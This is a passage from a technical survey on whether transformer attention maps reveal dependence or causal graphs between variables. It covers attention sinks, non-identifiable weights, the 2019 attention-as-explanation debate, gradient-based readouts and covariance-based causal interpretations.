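A sink can look like a hub in a learned graph. In iTransformer, each token represents a variable, so if one sensor's token becomes a sink, its column fills with large weights and the sensor appears to influence the whole network. Removing the sink does not necessarily fix the graph. Suppose X3 puts 0.97 on a sink and 0.015, 0.010 and 0.005 on X0, X1 and X2. The row correctly shows that X3 depends on almost nothing. If an analyst deletes the sink's column and rescales the row to sum to 1, the weights become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which creates a false edge from X3 to X0.

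### Weights without their value vectors

If a token puts weight 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 and weight 0.1 on a vector of length 20, the contributions have lengths 0.09 and 2. The token with the smaller weight contributes about 22 times as much but ranks lower in the attention map.

A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, so *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. The two measures can differ greatly for sinks, which are tokens that attract much of the weight. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token, which is a sink, has much shorter value vectors than the average of the other tokens.

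The length of a contribution can still mislead, because a long vector may carry no information about its variable. FT-Transformer, the model for tables described earlier, adds a trained offset to the token of each numerical column, and the offset is the same in every row. If a head's value matrix removes the part of the token that depends on the cell and turns the offset into a vector of length 5, a weight of 0.9 gives a contribution of length 4.5, whatever the cell contains. Both the weight and the length suggest a strong link, although the head passes on no information about the column.

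Factored attention avoids most of this problem within a head, because its value vectors depend only on the symbol. This helps explain why Caredda and Pagnani could recover protein contacts from the attention weights alone. In an ordinary transformer, the value vectors depend on everything in the token, so weights in two columns of the map are not directly comparable.

### Different weights with the same output

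Suppose two thermometers, A and B, sit in the same tank and always show the same reading, and a model predicts the pressure from them. If their value vectors are also equal, the attention layer can put a weight of 0.8 on A and none on B, or 0.4 on each, without changing the prediction, so training on prediction error does not favor either split. The dependence in the data is the same in both cases. Both thermometers are marginally dependent on the pressure, but neither is conditionally dependent on it given the other, because the second reading adds no information.

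Real sensors are rarely exact copies, but near-copies have a similar effect. Small differences in initialization can then determine which of the two gets the edge. This may partly explain why Kovalenko and colleagues' matrices differed between training runs.

Even without copies, an attention layer may have many sets of weights that give the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Suppose three tokens have one-number value vectors of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The output and the sum-to-one rule give only two equations for three unknown weights.

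The same counting of equations works in general. Take a row of weights over n tokens whose value vectors have length d. The output gives d equations, and the sum-to-one rule gives one more. If n is greater than d + 1, the weights can move in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. The softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive and gives another valid row. For 207 traffic sensors and value vectors of length 16, the weights of one sensor can move in at least 190 independent directions. The argument does not show any such freedom for a table with ten columns and value vectors of the same length.

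Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, both sets of weights have the same effective attention of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. It gives the same output of 2, but it no longer sums to 1, and in general it can contain negative numbers. In this example it is also proportional to the values. We cannot tell from it which of the two sets of weights the layer used, because the output does not contain that information.

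The team applied the method to BERT, an early transformer language model whose value vectors have length 64. Raw and effective attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens. For longer texts, the correlation between them fell as length increased. In the middle layers, raw weights peaked on the marker that separates sentences. That peak disappeared in the effective weights, so it did not affect the layers' output.

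Later work has narrowed this result. According to *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Brunner and colleagues did not account for how a layer produces its weights. The layer computes its scores from queries and keys of limited length, so it cannot produce every alternative row of weights, and shorter keys may make the weights more identifiable. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines a different projection that also removes the ambiguity but keeps the weights a probability distribution.

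The ambiguity is also specific to each input. If the next input gives the three tokens values of 1, 2 and 6, the first set of weights produces 2.6 and the second produces 3.2. A layer with one fixed map has to fit both inputs, and with enough varied inputs only one set of weights fits them all, unless some variables are combinations of others. Non-identifiability is therefore a stronger objection to the map of a single input than to a factored layer or an adaptive adjacency.

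### Tokens that mix several variables

An attention map labels its rows and columns with the original variables, but after the first layer, each token can mix information from several variables. Suppose that the token of X1 then consists of 70% information from X0 and 30% from X1. If X2 puts a weight of 0.8 on that token in the second layer, the map shows a strong link to X1, but 0.56 of that weight falls on information from X0 and only 0.24 on information from X1.

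Attention weights can also misrepresent the flow of information because residual connections add each token's old vector to the output of the attention layer. If the old vector has length 10 and the attention output has length 1, the layer changes the token by at most a tenth, even if one weight in its row is 0.99. The residual connection can also preserve all of a token's own information when the token puts no weight on itself, so the diagonal of the attention map does not show how much of a variable is left in its token.

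Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT with gradients, which show how strongly a token's vector responds to small changes in each input word. They used 408 sentences with an average of 58 tokens. The median share of the total contribution that came from a token's own input word was 30.6% after the first of the twelve layers, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word contributed the most to 30% of the tokens.

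A trained linear map could still recover the original word from 93% of the last layer's tokens. The labels on a late layer's attention map are therefore mostly right about which word a token started from, but they are a poor guide to where its information came from. Averaging attention maps over layers, as Dubbeldam and colleagues do, treats rows and columns as the same variables in every layer. Gradient readouts, which the next section describes, avoid this problem by tracing the output back to the original inputs.

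### The attention-as-explanation debate

These mechanisms were part of a debate that began in 2019 among language processing researchers. Many papers had used heat maps of attention over the words of a text to explain a model's decisions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention provides such explanations in text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Most of its models used a recurrent network, not a transformer. The network read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word, and a single attention layer then averaged these vectors into one for the prediction.

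Jain and Wallace first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word and the change in the prediction when the word is removed. The average Kendall's τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, τ was between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that token mixing in the recurrent network caused the weaker correlation, since each word's vector can contain information from the whole text even though the model has only one attention layer.

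They then changed the weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", with essentially the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few telling words seem to decide the positive cases and changing the weights did change the prediction.

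Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the attention layer's own inputs by importance, whatever the earlier layers had done. They set chosen weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. In their main models, whose last attention layer weighs sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision.

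Serrano and Smith also removed items one by one, from the most to the least important, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In ten of the 16 models they tested whose encoders mix information between words or sentences, a ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the documents. In models that did not mix words before the attention layer, the attention ranking did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe one. Part of the insensitivity to removal comes from the documents, since a text with several sentences about sport will keep its label if it loses one of them.

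Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to Jain and Wallace. They objected that the alternative weights came from a separate search for each text, without a model that would produce them. A binary classifier reduces a review of 179 words to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights produce the same number. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

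They backed this with four tests. In one, they trained the same classifiers with equal weights on all words. On news articles, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with attention, so the weights could not have explained much. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 with equal weights, so attention did matter there. In another test, they retrained the models from eight random starts to measure how much the weights vary without any adversary. The weights were stable on short film-review sentences but varied a lot on the negative diabetes cases.

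They also trained complete adversaries, models that had to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible. On average, the adversaries' weights differed substantially from the originals, while their F1 scores stayed within 0.01. This supports Jain and Wallace, although the weights differed less from the originals than in the separate searches.

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights were useful outside the model that learned them. They gave the weights to a much simpler classifier that processes each word without context, and compared its F1 scores.

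| Weights used by the simple classifier | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best or nearly the best on all four datasets, and the adversary's were much worse on three. The trained weights therefore contain information about which words matter that another model can use, as Kovalenko and colleagues' matrices did for faults. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's decision depends on what the explanation is for. A plausible explanation only needs to make sense to a reader, while a faithful one has to reflect how the model reached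 its decision. They agreed that attention does not reliably provide a faithful explanation.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) examines this question in the transformer language models GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 and OPT, and notes that earlier experiments mostly used classifiers. It first verifies that an intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention weight, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first step, a lack of change could mean that the intervention had failed to move the attention weight. Fore and colleagues' experiment on the forecaster Chronos-2, described earlier, is a close counterpart for time series.

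### Explaining a prediction and matching the data

The debate was about whether attention weights explain a model's prediction, not whether they match dependence in the data. Weights can do either without the other.

Suppose a model learned to predict X2 in the chain while the sensor for X1 was often broken, so it relies mostly on X0. A weight of 0.9 on X0 may then be a faithful explanation of the model's prediction, since changing X0 changes the prediction and changing X1 hardly does. But an edge between X0 and X2 would be wrong in a graph of conditional dependence, because they are independent given X1.

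Suppose a two-layer model puts a weight of 0.9 on X1 in both layers when it updates X2. Shuffling the first layer's weights may leave the prediction unchanged, because the second layer attends to X1 again. In that case, the first layer's weights do not explain the prediction, but they still point to X2's true neighbour.

Testing attention weights as an explanation also requires different evidence from testing them as a dependence graph. An explanation can be tested by intervening on the model, as Jain and Wallace did, without knowing how the data arose. Gradients were a reasonable comparison for that purpose (though Jain and Wallace did not treat them as ground truth), but they too describe the model and not the data. Testing a learned dependence graph requires a known graph, and nobody has one for the words of a film review. The 2019 experiments therefore neither refute nor support the use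 of attention maps as dependence graphs. They are relevant because they show how loosely a weight can be tied to the output, and there is little reason to expect a weight that training hardly constrains to match the data.

### Comparing learned attention with a given graph

The Attention Graphs study by El and colleagues compares attention directly with a known graph. It uses graph transformers, in which each token is a node of a given network, to classify the nodes. The nodes are scientific papers linked by citations in two of the seven datasets, linked Wikipedia articles in two others, and linked web pages from a university in the remaining three. Each node's features describe which words or nouns it contains.

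Two of the variants tested allow attention between all pairs of nodes. One adds a bonus to each pair's score that is larger when the nodes are closer in the given network. The other uses no information about the network, so its attention depends only on the nodes' content. El and colleagues kept the strongest entries of each attention map, roughly as many as the given graph has edges, and computed the F1 score against that graph. The table shows the results for one layer with one head. It also shows the F1 expected from guessing the same number of edges at random, which equals the share of all ordered pairs that are true edges.

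| Dataset | F1 with distance bonus | F1 without | F1 by chance | Accuracy with bonus | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora (papers) | 46.8% | 0.13% | 0.14% | 85% | 69% |
| Citeseer (papers) | 28.2% | 0.22% | 0.08% | 75% | 69% |
| Chameleon (Wikipedia) | 51.0% | 0.76% | 0.70% | 57% | 49% |
| Squirrel (Wikipedia) | 84.1% | 0.07% | 0.80% | 40% | 35% |
| Cornell (web pages) | 57.4% | 0.21% | 0.89% | 65% | 69% |
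| Texas (web pages) | 58.4% | 0.61% | 0.97% | 77% | 75% |
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 58.1% | 1.48% | 0.82% | 80% | 81% |

Without the bonus, the attention maps matched the given graph about as well as random guessing, and sometimes worse. Adding a second layer or head did not change this much, and the best score among these configurations was 3.7%, for Texas. The variant with the bonus matched far better, but its scores already included the graph, so its F1 measures how closely its attention followed the graph it was given, not whether it discovered the edges.

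The web-page datasets are the clearest evidence that accuracy does not determine the attention pattern. On Texas and Wisconsin, the two variants' accuracies differed by at most two percentage points, less than the variation between repeated runs, but one variant attended along the links and the other placed almost no attention on them. MTGNN's three formulas for its learned matrix raised the same problem.

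Hyperlinks and citations are not the same as statistical dependence, so the low scores are limited evidence that attention misses dependence. On the university sites, linked pages usually belong to different categories, so a classifier has little to gain from averaging over a page's neighbours. The Cora result is harder to explain this way, because 81% of citations there join papers on the same topic, and the variant without the graph was 16 percentage points less accurate. Following the citations would evidently have helped, but training did not find them. The words in the papers may not have been enough to identify them. Another section also reports near-chance recovery for tables, in tests where the true graph did generate the data.

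The maps of the unrestricted variant, however, had vertical stripes, which means that nearly all nodes put a large weight on the same few nodes. El and colleagues call these reference nodes and suggest that the model classifies a node by comparing it with them. Attention sinks would produce the same stripes, and we cannot tell from the weights alone which explanation is right. If the value vectors of the reference nodes turned out to be very short, the sink would be the better explanation, and we could infer nothing about the network from the apparent hubs.

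## Reading the graph by other means

A transformer can rely on the right variables even if its attention maps look nothing like the dependence graph. Some researchers who accept the criticisms of attention maps therefore still expect a well-trained model to contain the graph. They try to recover it by measuring how the output responds to changes in each input, or by processing the attention weights before interpreting them.

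### A theorem about forecasting

Wang and colleagues apply a decoder-only transformer, the type behind GPT, to time series. It receives the last L values of every variable, one token per value, and predicts the next value of every variable. A lagged edge runs from a past value to a present value that it directly causes. Ten variables with five lags give 50 input tokens and 500 possible edges, since each past value could affect each of the ten variables.

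The theorem identifies the edges from the distribution of a variable's next value given the whole past. For variable i and the value of variable j at lag ℓ, the score gradient energy is

H = E[(∂ log p(x_i,t | past) / ∂x_j,t−ℓ)²]

The derivative measures how much the distribution shifts if that one past value changes slightly while the others stay fixed. E is the average over the data. Under four assumptions, the edge exists exactly when H is greater than 0.

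If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, H is the average squared slope of the best forecast, divided by the noise variance. In a time-series version of the chain, X1 equals 0.8 times the previous value of X0 plus noise of variance 0.36, and X2 depends on X1 in the same way. X2 has a correlation of 0.64 with X0 two steps earlier. But the best forecast of X2 is 0.8 times the previous value of X1, regardless of X0, so H is 0.8²/0.36 ≈ 1.78 for X1 and 0 for X0.

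Squaring the slope keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling. Suppose X2 is the product of the previous values of X0 and X1 plus noise, where X0 and X1 are independent standard Gaussians. X2 is uncorrelated with both parents. The slope of the forecast with respect to X0 equals X1, which averages 0, but the square of X1 averages 1, so H detects the edge.

If the derivative is zero everywhere, changing that past value never changes the distribution, so the target is conditionally independent of it given the rest of the past. This independence holds for every non-parent, because the target depends on the past only through its parents, and the faithfulness assumption in the table below rules it out for parents. The argument concerns the true distribution, so any model that learns this distribution well enough, not only a transformer, leads to the same graph.

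| Assumption | Meaning | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional exogeneity | Once the parents are known, hidden influences on the target are unrelated to its non-parents | A hidden variable drives X0 after one step and X1 after two. X0 then helps to forecast X1 and gets a false edge to it |
| No instantaneous effects | Every cause acts at least one time step earlier | X0 affects X1 after one step, and X1 affects X2 within the same step. The forecaster cannot see the current X1, so X0 gets a false edge to X2 |
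| Lag-window coverage | The window includes every direct cause | X1 affects X3 after one step and X2 after three. With a window of two steps, X3 is the best remaining trace of X1 and gets a false edge to X2 |
| Faithfulness | No effects cancel by coincidence | X0 raises X1 directly and lowers it equally through a hidden variable. The true edge has no visible effect |

Wang and colleagues argue that exact cancellation almost never happens, and they regard hidden causes and instantaneous effects as the real limitations. The theorem also requires that each past value can vary while the others stay fixed. The two identical thermometers from the previous section violate this condition and make a forecaster's gradients as ambiguous as its attention weights.

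### From the theorem to a graph

The true distribution is unknown, so the team computes a simpler score from the trained model. They train the model on squared error, so it learns only the mean of the next value. The score therefore misses some edges that the theorem covers. For example, let X1 be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance exp(X0), where X0 is the previous value. H is 0.5, but the mean forecast is 0 whatever X0 is, so its slope is 0 and the score misses the edge.

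They estimate the slopes with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from one prediction and divides it among the inputs of each layer, working backwards until every input token has a share, called its relevance. In the version they use, relevance is the input's value times a gradient, computed in one backward pass with modified rules for attention, normalisation and the nonlinear parts. The score of an edge is the average absolute relevance over all samples.

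For a linear forecast from standardised Gaussian inputs, relevance and the squared slope rank the candidates in the same order. The rankings may differ for a nonlinear forecast, because relevance is low for an input whose effect is steepest near zero. As a check, the team moved each input by one standard deviation and measured the average change in the prediction, which correlated strongly with relevance. This test changes the model's inputs, not the system that generated the data, so it supports relevance only as a description of the model.

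The last step keeps the k highest-scoring candidates for each target. The simulated graphs had three parents per variable on average, and k = 3 is consistent with the reported scores. On linear data, the F1 score changed considerably when k was far from three. Ranking all candidates across the whole graph and keeping the highest-scoring ones worked better when some variables had many more parents than others.

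### Comparison with classical methods

The simulations start from a linear system of ten variables with lags of up to five steps, then change one property at a time. The main baselines are PCMCI, which extends the PC algorithm's independence tests to time series, DYNOTEARS, which fits a sparse linear model, and VAR-LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. The table shows F1 scores. In the last two rows, the series consists of segments that each have their own random graph. The scores in those rows are for a million samples.

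| Simulated data | Transformer | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Linear, lags up to 50 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Neural-network effects, noise added | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Neural-network effects, noise mixed in | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
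| Linear, 2 segments | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Linear, 10 segments | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

On linear data, the transformer does no better than methods designed for such data. It outperforms them when there are nonlinear effects, long lags or changing graphs, although its scores fall sharply in the hardest settings. It also needs a lot of data. With two segments, its F1 rose from 0.62 at 50,000 samples to 0.79 at a million, but with ten segments it rose only from 0.20 to 0.25. Changing graphs were much easier to learn when only a small part of the graph changed between segments.

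PCMCI's low scores reflect its cut-off more than its ranking of the edges. On the linear data with 100 variables, it found every true edge but added about 2,500 false ones. A test at the 5% significance level would accept about that many of the system's 50,000 possible edges by chance. The same calculation predicts the number of false edges for 10, 25 and 50 variables almost exactly. The transformer's top-k rule, by contrast, kept roughly the right number of edges. PCMCI might have scored much higher if it had also kept only its three strongest candidates per variable.

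### Hidden common causes

The theorem does not hold if an unmeasured variable drives two measured ones. Suppose a hidden H affects X0 after one step and X1 after two, both with coefficient 0.8, and all variables have variance 1. The previous value of X0 then has a correlation of 0.64 with X1. A perfect forecaster therefore uses that value to predict X1, with a slope of 0.64, and the readout shows an edge from X0 to X1 that does not exist. Better training cannot remove this edge, because X0 does help to predict X1.

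Wang and colleagues tested this by hiding variables. The transformer's F1 score fell from 0.95 with none hidden to 0.86 with three, 0.80 with five and 0.60 with ten, and they concluded that it learns spurious links. That conclusion follows from the theory, but these scores are poor evidence for it. The transformer found every true edge in all four cases. Its F1 fell because the number of true edges between visible variables dropped from about 27 to about 13, while the top-k rule still proposed 30 edges. With ten variables hidden, about 17 of the proposed edges had to be false, so F1 would have fallen to about 0.6 even if the hidden variables had created no spurious dependence.

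PCMCI provides better evidence, since its cut-off does not fix the number of edges. Its false edges rose from 25 with no hidden variables to 53 with ten. DYNOTEARS, which penalises weak edges, gained no false edges and kept an F1 of 0.93.

To remedy this, the team passes the transformer's graph to L-PCMCI, a search method that allows for hidden causes, and has it test only the edges the transformer proposed. This was substantially more accurate than the transformer alone. Some of that gain may come from deleting surplus edges that the top-k rule had forced into the graph. For instantaneous effects, the team adds every possible same-time edge to the transformer's graph and prunes the result with a classical method.

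### Depth and the choice of model

The team also compared relevance scores with attention weights as ways to read the graph from the same models. The attention weights gave much more accurate graphs in one-layer transformers than in four-layer ones, and these graphs agreed better with the relevance scores. In four-layer transformers, the weights revealed little of the structure, which fits the account of token mixing in the previous section. Relevance still worked better on the deeper models for nonlinear data and long lags, so depth helps the model learn the dependence even though it makes the attention weights a worse guide to it.

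If the graph comes from the forecast rather than attention, other networks should reveal it too. A convolutional network with the same readout performed about as well as the deep transformer in many settings. On CausalTime, a benchmark of air-quality, traffic and medical series with annotated graphs, the results were mixed. The table shows ROC AUC.

| Model | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
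| Transformer, gradient readout | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Simple two-layer network, gradient readout | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| JRNGC-F | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| PCMCI | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

JRNGC-F is a forecasting network that relies on a closely related idea, since its training penalises its input-output derivatives. The transformer in this test was reduced to one layer and one head. It received all the variables of a time step as one vector, so it had no attention between variables, and its training included a sparsity penalty on the gradients. The results support reading the graph from gradients, but they do not support the claim in the paper's title, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, since a plain network did better on two of the three datasets.

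Chronos-2, the pretrained forecaster whose attention Fore and colleagues edited, gave poorer graphs. It forecast three linear datasets well without further training, but the graphs from its gradients were inaccurate, so a model that has learned to forecast many kinds of series has not necessarily learned the dependencies of a new one. Adding a vector that identifies each variable improved the graphs, even when the vector was random. Fine-tuning on the data improved both the forecasts and the graphs.

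### Substituting amino acids

A derivative requires inputs that can change by small amounts, and amino acids cannot. The categorical Jacobian, which Zhang and colleagues introduced for protein language models, replaces them instead. Thorstenson describes the procedure:

1. Run the model on the natural sequence and record its scores for all 20 amino acids at every position.
2. Replace the amino acid at position i with each of the 19 others in turn, and record how the scores change at every other position j.
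3. Arrange the changes for each pair of positions in a block with one row per substituted amino acid and one column per scored amino acid.
4. Subtract the averages from each block and take its Frobenius norm, which gives one number per pair.
5. Remove the background of positions that score highly with everything, and average the two directions.

For a Potts model, this recovers the couplings exactly. The score of amino acid a at position j is a term for j alone plus a sum of couplings W_ij(s_i, a), one for each other position i. Replacing s_i with b changes the score by W_ij(b, a) − W_ij(s_i, a), and subtracting the average over b removes the second term. This leaves the coupling, up to the centring already used in scoring Potts models. If i and j are linked only through a third position, the block is zero because that position does not change during the substitution.

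A transformer's response to a substitution can also depend on the rest of the sequence, so its Jacobian describes the dependence around one particular protein. Reading the graph from the Jacobian still works well on natural proteins. Thorstenson reports that Zhang and colleagues reached a precision at L of about 0.80 with ESM-2 on 1,431 proteins, compared with 0.61 for a baseline that inverts the alignment's covariance matrix. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* replicated the finding on 50 of those proteins.

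For a protein with 150 positions, the categorical Jacobian requires 2,851 runs of the model, while an attention readout requires one. Thorstenson found the readout to be about 150 to 1,600 times faster. On the 29 proteins that ESM-2 had probably not seen in training, a single attention head did about as well as the categorical Jacobian (0.40 against 0.37, a difference within the noise). But selecting the head requires known contacts, which the categorical Jacobian does not need. Heads could not be selected this way in a domain where no edges are known, such as a little-studied gene network.

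Thorstenson also built a version that measures how far a position's internal vector moves, for models that do not score every amino acid at every position. Where both versions apply, their results have a correlation of about 0.95 across proteins. In the two models trained to predict amino acids from left to right, the vector version reached precisions of only 0.06 and 0.01, so it did not recover the contacts missing from those models' attention maps.

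A more faithful readout also does not make the model's dependence match the data's. Batra and Keluskar used the categorical Jacobian in their renaming test. On the protein ubiquitin, ESM-2's precision fell from 0.74 to 0.05 when they randomly renamed the amino acids, while a Potts model refitted to the renamed alignment stayed at 0.32. To check whether the renamed sequences were simply too unusual for ESM-2, they measured how much the probability it assigned to them dropped. That drop levelled off once they had renamed six of the 20 amino acids, but the overlap with the original contacts kept falling, by more than a factor of ten. The Jacobian showed how the model responded to each substitution, but that response no longer indicated how the columns vary together.

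### Following attention along its paths

Another correction takes less computation. It keeps the attention weights but accounts for how successive layers combine them. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a method, GAtt, for graph attention networks, which compute attention only along the edges of a given graph. To explain the output for one node, GAtt finds every place where an edge enters the computation, multiplies the edge's weight there by the weights on all later steps of the path to the output, and adds up the results.

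In their example, an edge into the target node has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Information that arrives in the first layer is then multiplied by the target node's weight on itself in the second layer, which is 0.25. The edge therefore scores 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, while averaging the layers gives 0.575.

The chain with two identical layers from the first section shows how GAtt differs from multiplying whole attention maps. The product gave 0.17 for the indirect link between X0 and X2. GAtt credits that flow to the edge from X0 to X1, where it occurred. It scores the edge from X1 to X2 at 0.75 and the direct link from X0 to X2 at 0.

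Shin and colleagues tested whether GAtt's scores predict the effect of weakening an edge. In a two-layer network on Cora, the correlation between an edge's score and the resulting loss of confidence was 0.85, compared with 0.18 for layer averages. In GATv2, a variant that computes its attention scores differently, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.01, respectively. On synthetic graphs where the relevant edges are known, GAtt separated them from the rest better than averaging did. In one of these tests, which traces how an infection spread, a three-layer network's ROC AUC was 0.998 with GAtt and 0.879 with averages. GAtt can only rank the edges of a supplied graph, so it shows which known links a model used but cannot discover new ones.

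### Attention as a covariance matrix

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, try to obtain a causal graph from the attention map of a single input. They start from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, in which every variable is a weighted sum of independent noise terms, its own and those of its ancestors. With noise terms U of variance 1, the chain becomes:

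X0 = U0

X1 = 0.8 U0 + 0.6 U1

X2 = 0.64 U0 + 0.48 U1 + 0.6 U2

If the matrix M holds these weights, the covariance of the variables is MMᵀ. The output of an attention layer is also a weighted sum, AV, where A is the attention matrix and V holds the value vectors. Rohekar and colleagues treat A as M and V as the noise. The covariance of the output is then A C Aᵀ, where C is the covariance between the values of different tokens. They take C to be the identity matrix, which leaves AAᵀ.

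The remaining steps are classical structure learning. The method converts AAᵀ into correlations and then into partial correlations, and uses these to test for independence in a graph search. The search resembles the PC algorithm but also allows for hidden common causes. The method uses only the last layer's attention and treats the earlier layers as context. Each input has its own attention map and therefore its own graph.

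This can work where the raw weights would mislead. Rescaling the rows of M to sum to 1 does not change the correlations, and it gives a map that a softmax can come arbitrarily close to. In that map, X2 puts a weight of 0.37 on X0, 0.28 on X1 and 0.35 on itself. The raw weights favour the indirect link, but the partial correlations give the correct chain. The method does badly on the hand-built head from the first section:

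| Pair | Partial correlation, rescaled M | Partial correlation, hand-built head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X0 - X1 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| X1 - X2 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| X0 - X2 | 0 | 0.47 |

In the hand-built head, X0 and X2 both put most of their weight on X1. Their rows are therefore similar, so the method gives X0 and X2 the strongest link, although they are the only pair with no link. The result depends on whether the attention weights are total effects of noise terms, as in M, and Rohekar and colleagues do not show that training makes them so.

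The step that sets C to the identity is also weak. Rohekar and colleagues justify it by the central limit theorem and the fact that the columns of V are different projections of the token vectors. The theorem explains why a sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian, but it doesn't imply that the covariance between two tokens is zero. If the projections were random and independent, the covariance of two tokens' values would be proportional to the dot product of the tokens' input vectors. C would then be the identity only if all those vectors were perpendicular and equally long, which is unlikely in the last layer, because earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens. For example, if every token attends only to itself, AAᵀ is the identity and the method finds no dependence, even if two tokens have the same value vector and their outputs are therefore perfectly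 correlated.

Even a correct covariance of the outputs would not show how the variables depend on each other. It describes how the numbers inside the tokens' vectors vary together for one input, while dependence between variables concerns how their values vary together over many inputs. The proof connects the two by assuming that each output vector uniquely identifies its input symbol, but any set of distinct vectors can do that, whatever the correlations between them.

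The method also cannot produce a negative correlation, because each entry of AAᵀ is a sum of products of attention weights, which are never negative. This is harmless in many graphs, such as a chain with one negative link, because reversing the signs of some variables makes every correlation positive without changing which partial correlations are zero. But suppose X0 raises X1, X1 raises X2, and X0 also lowers X2 directly, with coefficients of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.8. If the variables have variance 1, the correlations are 0.8 for X0 and X1, 0.16 for X1 and X2, and −0.16 for X0 and X2. No choice of signs makes all three positive, so no attention map can represent them. Gene networks contain such loops, in which a regulator both activates and represses the same target.

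Rohekar and colleagues tested the method as a way to explain predictions. For a film review, it used the causal graph to propose small sets of words and removed each set, stopping when the model's prediction changed. For reviews of 60 tokens, the final sets had 3.5 words on average, compared with 13.1 for a search based on the attention weights and 6.4 for an improved version of that search. The graph evidently helps find words that matter to the model. The tests include no data with a known causal graph, so they do not measure whether the method recovers the true graph. Wang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because they found that attention weights in the deepest layer of a deep model revealed little of the true structure, and this method depends on that layer.

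In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), Rohekar and colleagues studied GPT models trained on the moves of Othello and chess games. Earlier work had shown that one can infer the state of the board from the internals of such a model. They consider the more general possibility that the model captures properties of the structural causal model that generated the moves, and they present causal graphs recovered from individual games. Exact rules make games a more controlled setting than film reviews. But a record of moves does not come with a true causal graph between them, so a plausible graph for one game does not show how accurately the method recovers graphs.

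## Training attention networks to output the graph

In most of the methods so far, the graph is a by-product of a model trained to forecast or to fill in missing values. Other researchers instead train a network to recover the graph itself. The network takes a whole dataset as input and outputs the edges, so its attention weights need not resemble the graph.

### Learning from simulated datasets

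This kind of training needs many datasets with known graphs. Few real ones exist, so researchers simulate them. Ke, Chiappa and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Induce Causal Structure*, build each training example in three steps:

1. Draw a random causal graph without cycles.
2. Give each variable a random rule that computes its value from its parents' values and noise. The rule may be linear, or a small neural network with random weights.
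3. Generate a dataset from these rules.

The network receives the dataset and outputs a probability for every possible edge. The training loss is the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the true graph. Training takes hours, but the trained network then needs only one forward pass for each new dataset, while PC or the graphical lasso must run its full procedure on each one.

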